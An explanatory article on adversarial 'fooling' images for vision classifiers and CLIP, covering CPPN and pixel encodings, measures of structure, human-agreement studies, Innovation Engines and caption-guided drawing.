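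The recognisable images came from people's choices, because the encoding alone did not make them likely. Secretan and colleagues generated CPPN images by random selection over similar numbers of generations, and these had more structure than random pixels but resembled nothing familiar. In the lecture slides *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley calls the space of CPPN images "desolate" because almost every random network draws the same sort of abstract pattern.

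Nguyen and colleagues ran AlexNet on a number of these images, and its top label was often related to the name that the human breeder had given the picture. They call this an existence proof that evolution with CPPNs can produce images that both people and the classifier recognise. It does not establish how often AlexNet would agree with people across the whole site. The two encodings also differed slightly, because Picbreeder's networks received each pixel's distance from the centre as an additional input. But the check does rule out the simplest explanation for the fooling images, that the encoding could not produce recognisable ones.

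An automatic search may not have been able to reach the recognisable images. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, took six pictures from Picbreeder and used the site's own software to evolve them again, selecting for resemblance to the originals. The search reproduced the simpler pictures only with much larger networks than necessary, and it never reproduced the more complex ones. On Picbreeder, a skull had emerged after just 74 generations. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, so a search that selected for resemblance to a skull would probably have discarded them. Stanley found a car while breeding from an alien's face, when the eyes moved down and became wheels.

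Getting a high score from a classifier is easier than reproducing these targets, because any picture of the right class will do. But search may face the same difficulty, since the ancestors of a recognisable dog need not score well as dogs. A failure of search could therefore explain the classes that stayed at low confidence, but not those that reached 99.99%, where search had nearly maximised the score. Even a perfect picture of a baseball could have scored at most 0.01 percentage points higher.

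## How can one tell a noise-like exploit from a structured one?

Pixel searches produce static and pattern networks produce stripes, so anyone can tell the two apart by eye. But judging by eye is slow for thousands of images and unreliable for those that fall in between. Researchers can instead measure compressed file size, the variation between neighbouring pixels, the frequency spectrum, how well the score survives cropping and blurring, and how often people agree with the machine's label.

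### Two images of 28 × 28 pixels

A greyscale image the size of an MNIST digit has 784 pixels, with values from 0 to 255. One such image could be uniform static, in which every pixel has its own random value. Another could be a white vertical bar, four pixels wide, with 12 black columns on either side.

Neighbour-to-neighbour variation is the average difference between pixels that touch horizontally or vertically. There are 756 horizontal pairs and 756 vertical ones. Two random values between 0 and 255 differ by about 85 on average, so the static averages about 85. Each row of the bar image has two jumps of 255, where black meets white, and all other pairs are equal. The average is

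28 × 2 × 255 / 1,512 ≈ 9.4.

Storing the static takes all 784 bytes, because no pixel helps to predict another. Seven numbers describe the bar: 12 pixels of value 0, 4 of value 255, and 12 of value 0, repeated for 28 rows.

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that cross the image once to fine ones that alternate at every pixel. A wave's energy is its squared strength. Leaving aside average brightness, 75% of the bar's energy lies in waves with at most three cycles across the image. Static spreads its energy evenly over all the waves, so only about 3.6% of its energy falls in that range.

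| Measure | Static | Bar |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between neighbours | 85.3 | 9.4 |
| Bytes needed | 784 | 7 |
| Energy in waves of up to three cycles | 3.6% | 75% |
| Pixels changed by a one-pixel sideways shift | 99.6% | 7.1% |

### How the image measures can mislead

Neighbour variation, the average difference between adjacent pixels, depends on contrast. Faint static that uses only 28 consecutive grey levels averages 9.3, almost the same as the bar's 9.4. Shuffling the pixels distinguishes the two because it keeps the grey values but destroys their arrangement. The bar's average rises to 62.5, while the static's stays at about 9.3. This test can fail for regular patterns such as black and white stripes one pixel wide, which average 127.5 before shuffling and 127.7 after. The stripes are detectable only if horizontal and vertical pairs are averaged separately, which gives 255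 and 0.

File size also mixes up grey values and arrangement. A shuffled copy of the bar needs only about 57 bytes with an ideal compressor, because it has just two values and six pixels in seven are black. Most of the saving from 784 bytes to 7 therefore has nothing to do with the bar's shape. Jacobus (2026), in *Finding the Edge of Chaos in a Ferromagnet*, corrects for this with two comparisons. If ρ is the compressed size divided by the original size, then

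order = ρ(shuffled) − ρ(image)

disorder = ρ(image) − ρ(sorted)

complexity = √(order × disorder).

The sorted copy arranges the pixels by brightness, which is about the simplest arrangement possible. Complexity is low both for static, which has no order, and for a checkerboard, which has almost no disorder. In simulated magnets, complexity peaked at the temperature where the material loses its magnetisation, and the peak was the same with three different compressors.

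For exploits, the order term is more useful than the full formula, which gives both the bar and static a complexity close to zero. Sorting the bar's pixels produces four white rows, which is the same bar on its side. Small images also need care because, as Jacobus notes, the file header makes up more of the total. The fixed parts of a PNG file take 57 bytes. Such overhead can even make the compressed file larger than the original, as *Disc-Cover Complexity Trends in Music Illustrations from Sinatra to Swift* (2025) points out for ZIP.

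A deeper problem is that file size adds structure and randomness together. Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, separate them by splitting the description of an image x into two parts:

L(x) = K(m) + l(x given m),

where K(m) is the length of a model that captures the regularities, and the second term is the number of bits still needed for the details. Static has almost no model and a great deal of detail. The split has to be estimated, since no program can find the shortest model with certainty. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) takes a related approach and counts as structure only what an observer with limited computing power can learn. This excludes the output of a random number generator, which a short program can reproduce but no ordinary compressor can shorten.

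Elmoznino and colleagues also distinguish between kinds of structure, by measuring how much extra information the model of a whole image needs once the models of its parts are known. They evolved CPPN images for 600 generations, scoring them by either this measure or plain model size. Selection for model size filled the images with unrelated horizontal and vertical bands, while selection for the new measure produced repeated motifs and shared colours. They ran each search only three times, and the measure relies on networks that resemble CPPNs, so it may favour images that CPPNs produce easily. Still, the bands appeared without any image classifier, so bands in a fooling image need not come from the classifier.

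### Frequencies in recent attacks

An image's power spectrum is not always enough to tell noise from structure, because it records how much energy each wave has but not where its crests fall. Moving the crests at random can turn a picture with sharp edges into a cloudy texture with the same spectrum. A fine, perfectly regular grid also has its energy at high frequencies, where much of the energy of static lies.

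Most recent measurements are of small perturbations to photographs. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) describes a common method, which transforms each colour channel into frequencies, averages the energy over rings of equal frequency and divides by the total energy. *SRAP* (2026) instead uses the table that sets how coarsely JPEG stores each frequency, and counts the coarsely stored frequencies as high.

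The encoding affects the spectrum here too. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) compared attacks that change pixels directly with one that changes the input to an image generator. The generator attack's perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies, while those of the pixel attacks had more energy at high frequencies.

The frequencies that fool an evaluator also depend on its architecture. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, removed the high frequencies from attacked photographs and then gradually restored them. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of convolutional networks first rose to about 40% and then fell to zero as the middle and high frequencies returned. Transformers already made extra errors at low and middle frequencies.

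Results conflict for models that combine images and text. According to *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026), attacks on CLIP depend on middle and high frequencies, and attacks restricted to low frequencies are inefficient. But in *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), low-frequency attacks on models that answer questions about pictures worked about as well as high-frequency ones. A spectrum can therefore describe an exploit's form, but it is not a reliable way to detect exploits.

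### Cropping and blurring

The stability of an exploit's score depends on both the image and the evaluator. One can test it by cropping, shifting or blurring the image, running the evaluator again and recording how far the score falls. A score that depends on exact pixel values should usually fall after smaller changes than one that depends on a broad shape. For example, averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours cuts the contrast of static to a third, while a white bar four pixels wide keeps a white core two pixels wide.

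There is some evidence that blurring can distinguish random noise from noise that an attack has aligned with the model, even when the two look alike to people. Zhou and Firestone (2018) note in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that most attacks on flat images stop working when the picture is rotated, resized or blurred. In the CLIP study, blurring attacked images sharply changed the model's internal descriptions of them, but its descriptions of clean images and of images with ordinary random noise stayed stable.

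However, stability also depends on what the search rewarded. The 45 high-scoring static images from Nguyen and colleagues' ImageNet search are noise-like but stable, because they had to survive ten crops. A fine grid is highly structured but may vanish under a slight blur. A fair test therefore needs changes that were not part of the original score, each applied at several strengths.

### Random images from the same encoding

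CPPN images are smooth and compressible even without selection, so an exploit's small file size does not show that the classifier favoured structure. One has to compare the exploit with random images from the same encoding before attributing its structure to the evaluator.

The interpretation of an average difference between neighbours depends on the baseline. In 28 × 28 static, this average has a mean of 85.3 and a standard deviation of about 1.9. An evolved pixel image with an average of 75 would be more than five standard deviations below the mean, strong evidence that something in the search had made it smoother. A CPPN image with an average of 9 would look far more structured, but that would not be evidence of an effect of the search if random CPPN images usually had similar averages.

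Random networks differ, though, in how simple their images are. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave networks random weights, drew their outputs as grey images and measured both frequency and compressibility. The two measures agreed closely. Nearly all ReLU networks produced simple images, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With sine or Gaussian activation functions, which Nguyen and colleagues' CPPNs also used, the images became much more complex as depth or weight size increased. The baseline networks should therefore match the evolved ones in network size, activation functions and weight size. Comparing a late CPPN with the first generation, which has no hidden nodes, would mix the effect of selection with that of growth.

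Khajehabdollahi, Martius and Levina (2021), in *Assessing aesthetics of generated abstract images using correlation structure*, show how easily a mismatched baseline can mislead. They generated 35,280 images from random CPPNs of 882 designs and measured how quickly the correlation between pixels fell with distance, which depended largely on the number of layers and neurons. They then asked 45 people to pick attractive images. The chosen images had longer-range correlations than the whole collection, and the difference was statistically significant. But people had mostly picked images from simpler networks, and when the researchers compared the chosen images with others from networks of the same size, they found no clear difference.

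For a fooling experiment, a good control is a second search with the same starting genomes, mutations and number of generations, but with survivors chosen at random. Its images show what the encoding and mutation produce on their own. If the exploits have more symmetry or repetition than these images, selection by the evaluator is a likely cause. If they don't, the structure probably comes from the encoding, even if the evaluator responds to it. The comparison should use several measures, because Teney and colleagues also found that different functions leave distinctive patterns that their complexity scores do not capture.

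A classifier can learn the typical look of images made with a particular encoding. Nguyen and colleagues retrained their ImageNet network with an extra class for fooling images, half of them from the first generation and half from the last. The retrained network assigned that class to 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images, which people had bred for other reasons. It had learned features common to CPPN images in general, not just features of successful exploits.

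### Can people guess the machine's label?

Human agreement tests whether an image contains visible clues to its label, which the other measures cannot do. Zhou and Firestone showed 48 of Nguyen and colleagues' CPPN fooling images to 200 people recruited online, of whom 185 remained after exclusions. Each image came with AlexNet's label and a random label from one of the other 47 images, and people guessed which one AlexNet had assigned to that image. They chose correctly 74% of the time, where chance is 50%, and most people chose correctly for 45 of the 48 images.

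A separate group chose from all 48 labels at once. Zhou and Firestone report that 88% of these people chose the machine's label more often than chance, and that the machine's label was among the five most popular answers for 63% of the images. Asking people "What is this?" instead of asking them to predict the machine's answer gave similar results.

Zhou and Firestone reversed the test for images that look like static. People saw eight of these images together, along with one label and five photographs of that class, and picked the image that best fitted the label. In this test, 81% of people did better than chance, and all eight images were matched to their label more often than the 12.5% expected from guessing. Zhou and Firestone mention that a small object, often near the centre, is visible in these images on very close inspection.

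The percentages of people who beat chance say little about how often they agreed with the machine. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and calculated the average agreement:

| Test | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| CPPN images, machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| CPPN images, machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
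| CPPN images, all 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Eight static images | 29.0% | 12.5% |

In the 48-label test, a person needed only two matches out of 48 to count as beating chance. By that standard, about 45% of people guessing without seeing the images would have counted as agreeing with the machine. None of the 335 people in the two versions of this test matched the machine on half or more of the images. Agreement also varied greatly between images. A picture labelled "chainlink fence" looked like one, but agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images.

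Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using superficial clues such as colour to rule out labels. They offered people four labels for each of ten images. When the alternatives were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the alternatives shared a visible feature with the image, they chose it 28.5% of the time, just above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, an orange curve that the network called a volcano could also suggest a lighter, a missile or a table lamp.

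In other experiments, Dujmović and colleagues varied the images. For the same ten classes, people agreed with the network more often than chance on the evolved images that others had judged most typical, but less often than chance on the least typical ones, although the network was equally confident about both. Agreement was higher for CPPN images than for evolved static, and higher for ImageNet than for MNIST, where people's agreement on static was at chance. The researchers also used gradients to turn random static into images that AlexNet or another network labelled with over 99% confidence, but people matched these to their labels only at chance level. Selecting CPPN images that fooled at least nine of ten networks did not help people either when the alternative labels were plausible.

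### What a choice between labels can show

The two teams disagree more about how to interpret the data than about the data itself. In the reviews published with Dujmović and colleagues' paper, Firestone replied that the original study set out only to test Nguyen and colleagues' statement that the images were "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Counting how many people beat chance is a reasonable way to test that statement. Firestone also reported that Nguyen now thought the phrase might have been an overstatement. Average agreement remained above chance in the reanalysis, which supports the limited conclusion that the phrase was an overstatement, but not the stronger idea that people and networks recognise these images in the same way.

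The results are compatible. If people prefer the machine's label to a random alternative 74% of the time, they should rank about 12 of the other 47 labels above it, which puts it around 13th out of 48. In the 48-label tests, Dujmović and colleagues found that it ranked ninth or tenth on average. People can therefore rule out many labels, but they usually cannot identify the machine's label.

The score depends largely on how hard the alternative labels are to rule out, so it isn't a fixed measure of how recognisable an image is. Random labels make the task easy, since an orange image is unlikely to be a penguin. Dujmović and colleagues instead chose alternatives that fitted the images, and in the experiment with ten networks they based these labels on what other people had said they saw. This made low agreement more likely.

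Forced choice is also a poor test of whether an exploit is noise-like, because evolved static can contain a faint clue to its label and a neat pattern of stripes may suggest no particular object. A test of recognition should have people name the image freely before they see any labels. To test whether selection by the evaluator produced the clues, the experiment should also include unselected CPPN images, each with the classifier's top label. Neither team included such images, so it is unclear how much of the 74% depends on selection and how much people would agree with the classifier about any CPPN image.

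## When does the same search produce recognisable objects?

Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that evolution would produce recognisable pictures, not ones that fooled AlexNet, and some of the pictures did look like their class once people knew the label. In 2015, and at greater length in 2016, the same three researchers presented almost the same search as a way to automate creativity, calling it an Innovation Engine. The two lines of work differ mostly in which images the researchers chose to show and how much the viewer knows about them.

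### A classifier as the measure of novelty

The idea came partly from the car that Stanley bred from an alien's face on Picbreeder. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, that accident inspired novelty search, an algorithm that has no target and selects whatever differs most from earlier results. Novelty search needs a measure of difference, and comparing pixels works badly for pictures. Any two images of random static differ at almost every pixel, so the search could keep producing static indefinitely.

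An Innovation Engine uses a trained network to measure difference, so a church and a mosque count as different but two patches of static need not. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a search that builds on candidates it has already evolved, pursues many goals at once, and uses a deep network to score how interesting each result is. The researchers built a simpler version, which ran MAP-Elites on CPPN images with the 1,000 ImageNet classes as categories and AlexNet's confidence as the score. Rumsey (2020) explains in *Procedural Content Generation via Diversity Engines* that they also tried novelty search and assigned each final image to its highest-scoring class.

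Such a search can explore a huge space of images, but the fixed list of classes limits what it can treat as new, so its standard of what is interesting never changes. Lehman, Risi and Clune (2016) acknowledge this limit in *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, which extended the method.

### Goal switching

Goal switching happens when a child of one class's champion becomes the champion of another class. Suppose a plain orange disc is the champion for "orange", and a mutation adds dark patches to it. The child may score worse as an orange but better than any earlier image as a jack-o'-lantern. A search for oranges alone would discard it, but MAP-Elites stores it as the new jack-o'-lantern champion and can breed from it later.

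Rumsey reports that each class in the Innovation Engine gained an average of 48.6 new champions during a run. Of these, 8.7 (17.9%) came from goal switches, in which the offspring of one class's champion became the champion of another. About 82% came from the class's own champion, even though it would be the parent only once in a thousand times if the program picks parents evenly from the archive. On that assumption, the champion of any one other class was roughly 4,600 times less likely to supply an improvement, but goal switches could come from 999 such classes.

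Varying the number of classes is a better test of whether the search needed the goal switches than counting them. The researchers ran the search on 1, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 randomly chosen classes, and both the median score and the number of goal switches rose at every step. They thought the switches caused the improvement, but a larger archive also holds more varied genomes to build on. Rumsey describes further tests of whether more classes make the champions' offspring more adaptable as inconclusive.

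This result seems to conflict with the fooling study, in which Nguyen and colleagues say, without publishing the data, that evolving one class at a time did not affect their results. They may have meant that the images were still unrecognisable, which could be true even if the scores differed. The score in the test of class numbers was also the classifier's confidence. More classes helped the search raise that confidence, but this does not mean that people could recognise the pictures more easily.

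Other evidence also suggests that switching between goals helps. *Many-objective Optimization via Voting for Elites* (2023) evolved image-producing networks against 14 objectives, keeping as few as 50 elites that each did well on a different subset. The method beat a simple single-objective search, and its performance depended on children winning places for subsets other than their parents'. Stanley lists a teapot, a penguin and a lamp among the Picbreeder images whose ancestors looked like something else. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports that the Innovation Engine's genomes were similar, by quantitative measures, to the compact ones that people bred on Picbreeder. Woolley and Stanley's searches for a single target picture had needed much larger networks than the Picbreeder originals. So pursuing many goals may help automatic search produce networks more like those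 that people bred.

### Why one set-up gave both kinds of image

The encoding affects whether the results are recognisable, but it cannot explain why one line of work reported fooling images and the other reported creative ones. No pixel genome produced an object that people would name unprompted. But CPPNs produced both the most striking fooling images, such as the baseball stitching and the grid of remote-control buttons, and the images that the researchers presented as creative. Both lines of work also used the same classifier, classes and score.

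The choice of examples explains much more. The fooling study opens with unrecognisable images that AlexNet labelled with at least 99.6% confidence. Near the end, it pairs other evolved images with training photographs they resemble, and lists a chain-link fence, a computer keyboard, a digital clock, a bagel, a strawberry and a monarch butterfly among the recognisable ones. Nguyen and colleagues say "some" images resemble their class, while *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* says "many" of the Innovation Engine's images do, but both words could describe the same archive of 1,000 champions.

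The researchers also entered a selection of the images in a student art competition at the University of Wyoming. The jury accepted 35.5% of submissions and gave awards to 21.3%, and the evolved images were accepted and won an award. Because the researchers picked the entries and the jury judged them as art, the award doesn't show how many of the 1,000 champions people could identify. Rumsey's thesis, which reports mixed results from evolving pictures of flowers, is more informative because it prints the highest-scoring flowers, a sample that Rumsey considered good and a sample that Rumsey considered bad.

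Whether people recognise the object in a picture can also depend on whether they know its label. A viewer who knows the label only has to find some feature that fits, which is much easier than picking the right label out of 48, as people had to do in the tests described earlier.

The recognisable examples also suggest that the search is likely to produce such images when the features that raise a class's score are easy for a CPPN to draw and are also features people use to recognise the object. A chain-link fence is little more than a repeated pattern, so an image that exaggerates the pattern still looks like a fence. Keyboards and monarch wings are similar, and a bagel is a simple symmetrical shape.

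### Objects scored from six directions

A flat image has to score well from only one point of view. Lehman and colleagues made the task harder by evolving three-dimensional objects. Their CPPN takes three coordinates and returns the density and colour of the material at that point. The program runs the network on a 20 × 20 × 20 grid of points and wraps a surface around the region where the density exceeds a threshold. It then renders the object six times, turning it by 45 degrees between views and tilting it by 5 degrees in every other view. GoogLeNet, a newer ImageNet classifier than AlexNet, scores each picture.

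For each class, the program multiplies the six confidences together, so a single bad view lowers the score much more than it would lower an average. An object with five views at 0.99 and one at 0.10 has an average of 0.84, almost the same as an object with all six views at 0.85. Their products are 0.095 and 0.377, so the consistent object scores about four times as high.

Lehman and colleagues made two runs of 2.5 million evaluations, each taking about three weeks on a gaming laptop. The run with changes to both the rendering and the search reached an average confidence above 0.85 in 18.2% of classes, compared with 15.1% for the run with only the rendering changes. With one run of each kind, the gap could be chance, but the version with both sets of changes also did better in shorter, repeated runs.

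By comparison, half of the ImageNet classes reached 88.11% with flat CPPN images. The classifiers and budgets differed, but the six views probably account for much of the drop, because a pattern that works from the front must also work from the side. Individual dog breeds and complicated scenes such as a grocery store did worst.

Many of the objects, including a goblet, a joystick and a bubble, were roughly symmetrical about a vertical axis, so a shape that looked right from one side looked right in all six views. Others contained several copies of one item, such as bananas or matchsticks, which raised the classifier's confidence just as repeated parts did in flat images. But the conch, the mask and the dalmatian were less regular, so neither the encoding nor the scoring forced every object into a symmetrical shape.

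### Background colour, lighting and more general classes

Besides the CPPN, the genome contained three numbers for the background colour and four for the lighting and the object's surface. Lehman and colleagues tested these additions in sets of ten runs, each of 70,000 evaluations. Evolving the background colour raised the scores significantly, but evolving the lighting did not.

The result suggests that the search used context as well as shape. Photographs of fish usually contain water, so GoogLeNet may respond more strongly to a fish shape on blue than on grey. Contrast alone could also explain the result, because a contrasting background makes any outline easier to detect, whatever colour usually surrounds the real object. Rendering each finished object on the backgrounds of other classes, some with equally strong contrast, would help to distinguish these explanations. If GoogLeNet's confidence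 in a fish were much lower on bright orange than on blue, context would be the likelier explanation.

Two changes to the search relate to goal switching. The first added broader categories, such as "dog", and scored each by summing the confidence over its classes. An object could then survive as a dog before it resembled any particular breed. The second made the program breed less often from champions whose offspring had stopped becoming champions. Both changes raised the scores, the second by more.

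### What people and printers made of the objects

Lehman and colleagues recruited 23 people through social media and asked them 20 questions. Each question named a class and showed three images to rank by how much they resembled it:

- the best view of an object evolved for that class, always with more than 0.95 confidence;
- a view that the classifier had given about 0.2 for that class;
- a high-confidence object from an arbitrarily chosen other class.

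People ranked the images for the named class significantly higher than those from the other class, which was never the overall favourite in any question. So at least some visible features of the objects fit their labels. But the researchers drew the questions only from the minority of classes in which evolution had reached high confidence. People also knew the label and saw the best of the six views. An arbitrary alternative is easy to rule out by colour or outline, as the studies of flat fooling images showed.

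The study gives weaker support to the claim that higher confidence means a more recognisable object. The significant difference Lehman and colleagues report is between images for the right class and images for the wrong one, not between images at 0.95 confidence and images at 0.2. If people found the 0.2 images nearly as recognisable, the rise in confidence from 0.2 to 0.95 would have improved recognisability only slightly.

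The researchers also chose five objects that were printable, colourful and interesting, had them printed in coloured sandstone, and ran GoogLeNet on photographs of the prints.

| Printed object | Classifier's response to the photograph |
|---|---|
| Starfish | starfish first |
| Mushroom | bolete, a wild mushroom, first; mushroom sixth |
| Jellyfish | conch first; jellyfish fifth |
| Hammerhead shark | hammer first; hammerhead eighth |
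| Goldfinch | lorikeet fifth; hummingbird ninth |

Only one object in five kept its intended label in first place, though most people would count the bolete as close enough. Lehman and colleagues conclude that key features survived printing. That seems fair, since the intended class still ranked in the top eight out of 1,000 for four of the objects. But the high confidence evidently depended on more than those features. Printing changed the material, lighting and background at the same time. The evolved hammerhead also consisted of two similar shapes, and the researchers printed only one.

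They also suggest that printed objects might confound recognition systems in the real world. The same sandstone starfish could therefore count as a sculpture or an attack, depending on whether its maker wanted to make a starfish or to fool such a system into detecting one that was not there.

### Larger models as judges

More recent work has replaced the fixed list of classes with foundation models, large networks trained on broad data that can compare or describe images of almost anything. Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, use one such model to steer simulated life forms towards a written description and another to propose new descriptions as the search goes on. Because the goals can now change, this removes the limit that Lehman and colleagues accepted. Exploits are still possible, since a model still scores how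 well the result fits the description.

*Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) uses a vision model to sort videos of behaviour in a game between two evolving sides, so nobody has to define the categories by hand. Its best results seemed to depend on keeping mutations that made no immediate difference to the score. These mutations preserved stepping stones, much as the other classes do in an Innovation Engine. The University of Oslo's *ICCC'24 update* describes the same approach for sounds, testing the offspring of one class in all the others.

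*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) is the closest successor to the experiments with CPPN images. It recreated Picbreeder with vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, in place of the human users. Each agent starts from a published image or a random population. In each of 20 generations, it looks at a numbered grid of CPPN images and picks the parents of the next grid. After the last generation, it publishes a favourite for other agents to build on. This is more like people breeding images than a search for 99.99% confidence, and 20 rounds of selection probably leave less room for finely tuned exploits than thousands of generations do.

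*The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), Sakana AI's own account of the work, describes agents that were instructed to produce images resembling familiar real-world objects but were not told which objects. The subtitle's question, whether agents can be creative "when nobody tells them what to create", therefore applies only to the choice of object. Even with this instruction, the resulting collection differed clearly from the one that people had bred. The agents also rate one another's images, but a high rating does not show that a person would recognise the object.

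## What do strokes and polygons find when a text-image model keeps score?

A search that uses AlexNet as its evaluator can target only the 1,000 classes AlexNet recognizes, but CLIP can compare a picture with any caption. In 2021 several groups used CLIP to guide drawings made of triangles or brush strokes. Many of the results clearly resemble what the caption describes. Others are high-scoring nonsense, have the caption's words written in them, or repeat the same object many times.

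### How CLIP scores a drawing

CLIP uses one network to turn a picture into a list of numbers and another to do the same for a caption. Training brought the lists for matching pictures and captions closer together. Frans, Soros and Witkowski (2021), in *CLIPDraw*, used a version with 512 numbers in each list. If u is the picture's list and v is the caption's, then

CLIP score = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

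where u · v multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the lists as arrows in space. The score is the cosine of the angle between the arrows: 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Real drawings score far below 1. *CLIPDraw++* (Mathur, Marjit and colleagues, 2023) compared six drawing methods, whose average CLIP scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.34. Even the best average corresponds to an angle of about 70 degrees between the image and text embeddings. A search therefore still has plenty of room to raise the score when the drawing already looks right to people, whereas a search that has reached 99.99% confidence from a classifier has almost none. Raising the score for one caption also doesn't have to lower the scores for others, as it would with a classifier's classes, so a single picture can score well for many unrelated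 captions.

To draw from a caption, a program stores the positions and colours of shapes as numbers and renders them as a picture. It then adjusts the numbers to raise the picture's CLIP score, which measures how well the picture matches the caption. A gradient method, unlike evolution, needs a differentiable renderer, which calculates how a small change to each number would affect each pixel.

### Triangles evolved to fit a caption

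Tian and Ha tried 10, 25, 50 and 200 transparent triangles, each defined by ten numbers. They used an evolution strategy called PGPE, which scores random variations and uses the scores to estimate which direction to change each number. A search that keeps only the best variations gets much less information from each failed one.

In one test, PGPE and a simpler program that mutated a single drawing each fitted 50 triangles to a target picture, scored by pixel difference. After 10,000 steps, PGPE reached 99.62% and the simpler program reached 97.23%. The simpler program still had not caught up after 56 times as many steps, which is the fairer comparison because each PGPE step scores a whole pool of drawings.

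Captions took only 2,000 steps, but Tian and Ha needed three safeguards to get reasonable results:

- They averaged the score over random crops of the picture. A pattern that works only at one exact position gains little from this average, so the search is less likely to overfit to a single view.
- They put random noise behind the triangles. On a plain background, empty areas could serve as sky or paper and contribute to the score. With noise there, the triangles have to supply the picture.
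- They limited each triangle's opacity to 0.1, so that it hides at most a tenth of what lies behind it. Without the limit, a few triangles at the front could cover all the others, and changes to the hidden ones would not affect the score.

With these safeguards, up to 50 triangles worked well, but 200 gave mixed results. The picture for a long caption about Google's headquarters improved, while the one for "a picture of Tokyo" was poor. Tian and Ha suspected that too many triangles overlapped. A rough calculation supports this. Three random points in a square enclose 7.6% of its area on average, so a typical spot lies under about four of 50 random triangles, or 15 of 200. At the maximum opacity, each layer lets through 90% of the colour beneath it, so 66% of the bottom triangle's colour shows through four layers (0.9⁴), but only 21% shows through 15 (0.9¹⁵).

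Another possible reason is that the larger genome had four times as many numbers to set in the same 2,000 steps. When Tian and Ha fitted target pictures for 10,000 steps, extra triangles always helped. More triangles may also give the search more ways to raise the score without improving the picture. Tian and Ha compared the caption pictures by eye and gave no CLIP scores for them, so the Tokyo picture could be either a failed search or a successful exploit.

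Tian and Ha also ran a gradient method on 200 triangles with the same safeguards. Both methods produced pictures that fitted the captions, but the evolved ones had clearer boundaries between shapes. When matching a target picture, evolution used large triangles for the background and small ones for detail, while the gradient method added textures that were not in the target. Tian and Ha think evolution mainly adjusted where the triangles went, and the gradient method mainly adjusted how their colours blended. Since the encoding was the same, the search method also influences the form of the result. They caution that their gradient version only worked reasonably well, and that a well-tuned one would need a separate study.

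### Strokes, pixels and a generator on the same captions

CLIPDraw searches with gradients rather than evolution, but its experiments compare encodings under one evaluator. Each drawing is a set of curves on a white background, and each curve has three to five control points, a thickness, a colour and an opacity. The 256 curves in the comparison therefore take roughly 2,800 to 3,800 numbers, while a pixel genome for the same 224 × 224 picture takes 150,528.

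At each step, the program makes eight copies of the drawing, gives each a random change of perspective and a random crop, and adds up their CLIP scores. Frans and colleagues ran four versions for 250 steps each:

- Strokes with these random changes produced varied drawings that people could recognise.
- Pixels with the same random changes produced interesting textures, but the colours and shapes did not form a coherent picture.
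- The input vector of BigGAN, a trained image generator, produced detailed pictures but failed on captions unlike anything the generator could make.
- Strokes without the random changes scored highly and looked like nonsense.

The second and fourth versions each differ from the first in one way. Replacing strokes with pixels made the pictures less recognisable, and so did removing the random changes. No version used pixels without the random changes, so it is unclear whether strokes help when CLIP scores only a single fixed view. The evidence is example pictures judged by eye. Frans and colleagues hand-picked the examples elsewhere in the paper, but not in this comparison.

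They had expected strokes to capture shapes and outlines because fine texture is hard to draw with them. But 256 strokes can form a dense tangle, and the gradient gives a direction for moving every control point at once. A search can then use exact overlaps and edges much as it uses individual pixels. *StyleCLIPDraw* (Schaldenbrand, Liu and Oh, 2022) gives the same reason for cropping and shifting its own stroke drawings: the search can exploit small flaws in the model to get high scores from poor pictures.

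Fewer strokes leave less room for such detail. In CLIPDraw's pictures of the Eiffel Tower, 16 strokes gave a few straight lines, 32 and 64 began to suggest a square base and scaffolding, and larger numbers added shading and a background.

Some evidence suggests that people can see what the caption describes in augmented drawings. In Schaldenbrand and colleagues' survey, 139 people compared pairs of drawings made for the same caption. One drawing came from CLIPDraw, with the style of another picture applied afterwards, and the other came from a method that optimised caption and style together. People decided that neither drawing fitted the caption at all in only 9.1% of answers. But they read the caption before answering, and the researchers had kept the best-scoring of four drawings for each pair of caption and style. People would probably do worse if they had to name the drawings without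 a caption.

### Written words and repeated objects

Some of CLIPDraw's high-scoring features are easy for people to understand. The drawing for "Yeti taking a selfie" has letters resembling "Yeti" in a corner, and the one for "Third Eye" has traces of both words scattered across it. The drawing for "Hashtag" contains the word many times. The drawing for "a realistic painting of a sailboat" shows a fleet instead of one boat.

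CLIP learned from pictures and captions on the internet, where the words in a caption often appear in the picture, on signs, covers and labels. A drawn word is a reasonable clue to the caption, so CLIP can give a high score to an image of the word "yeti", which is an exploit if the user wanted a picture of a yeti.

Random crops do little to prevent written words or repeated objects in the drawings. A word remains readable after a small shift or change of perspective, and crops may even encourage repetition. A crop can miss a single sailboat but will almost always contain part of a fleet, so the fleet should score more consistently. The scattered words for "Third Eye" also fit this explanation. Frans and colleagues did not count words or objects with and without augmentation, which would test it.

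The encoding probably matters as well. CLIPDraw's strokes can be thin and fully opaque, which suits handwriting. Tian and Ha limit the opacity of their triangles, so a dark line would need about 22 of them stacked in the same place to hide 90% of the background, and writing a word would use up most of the genome.

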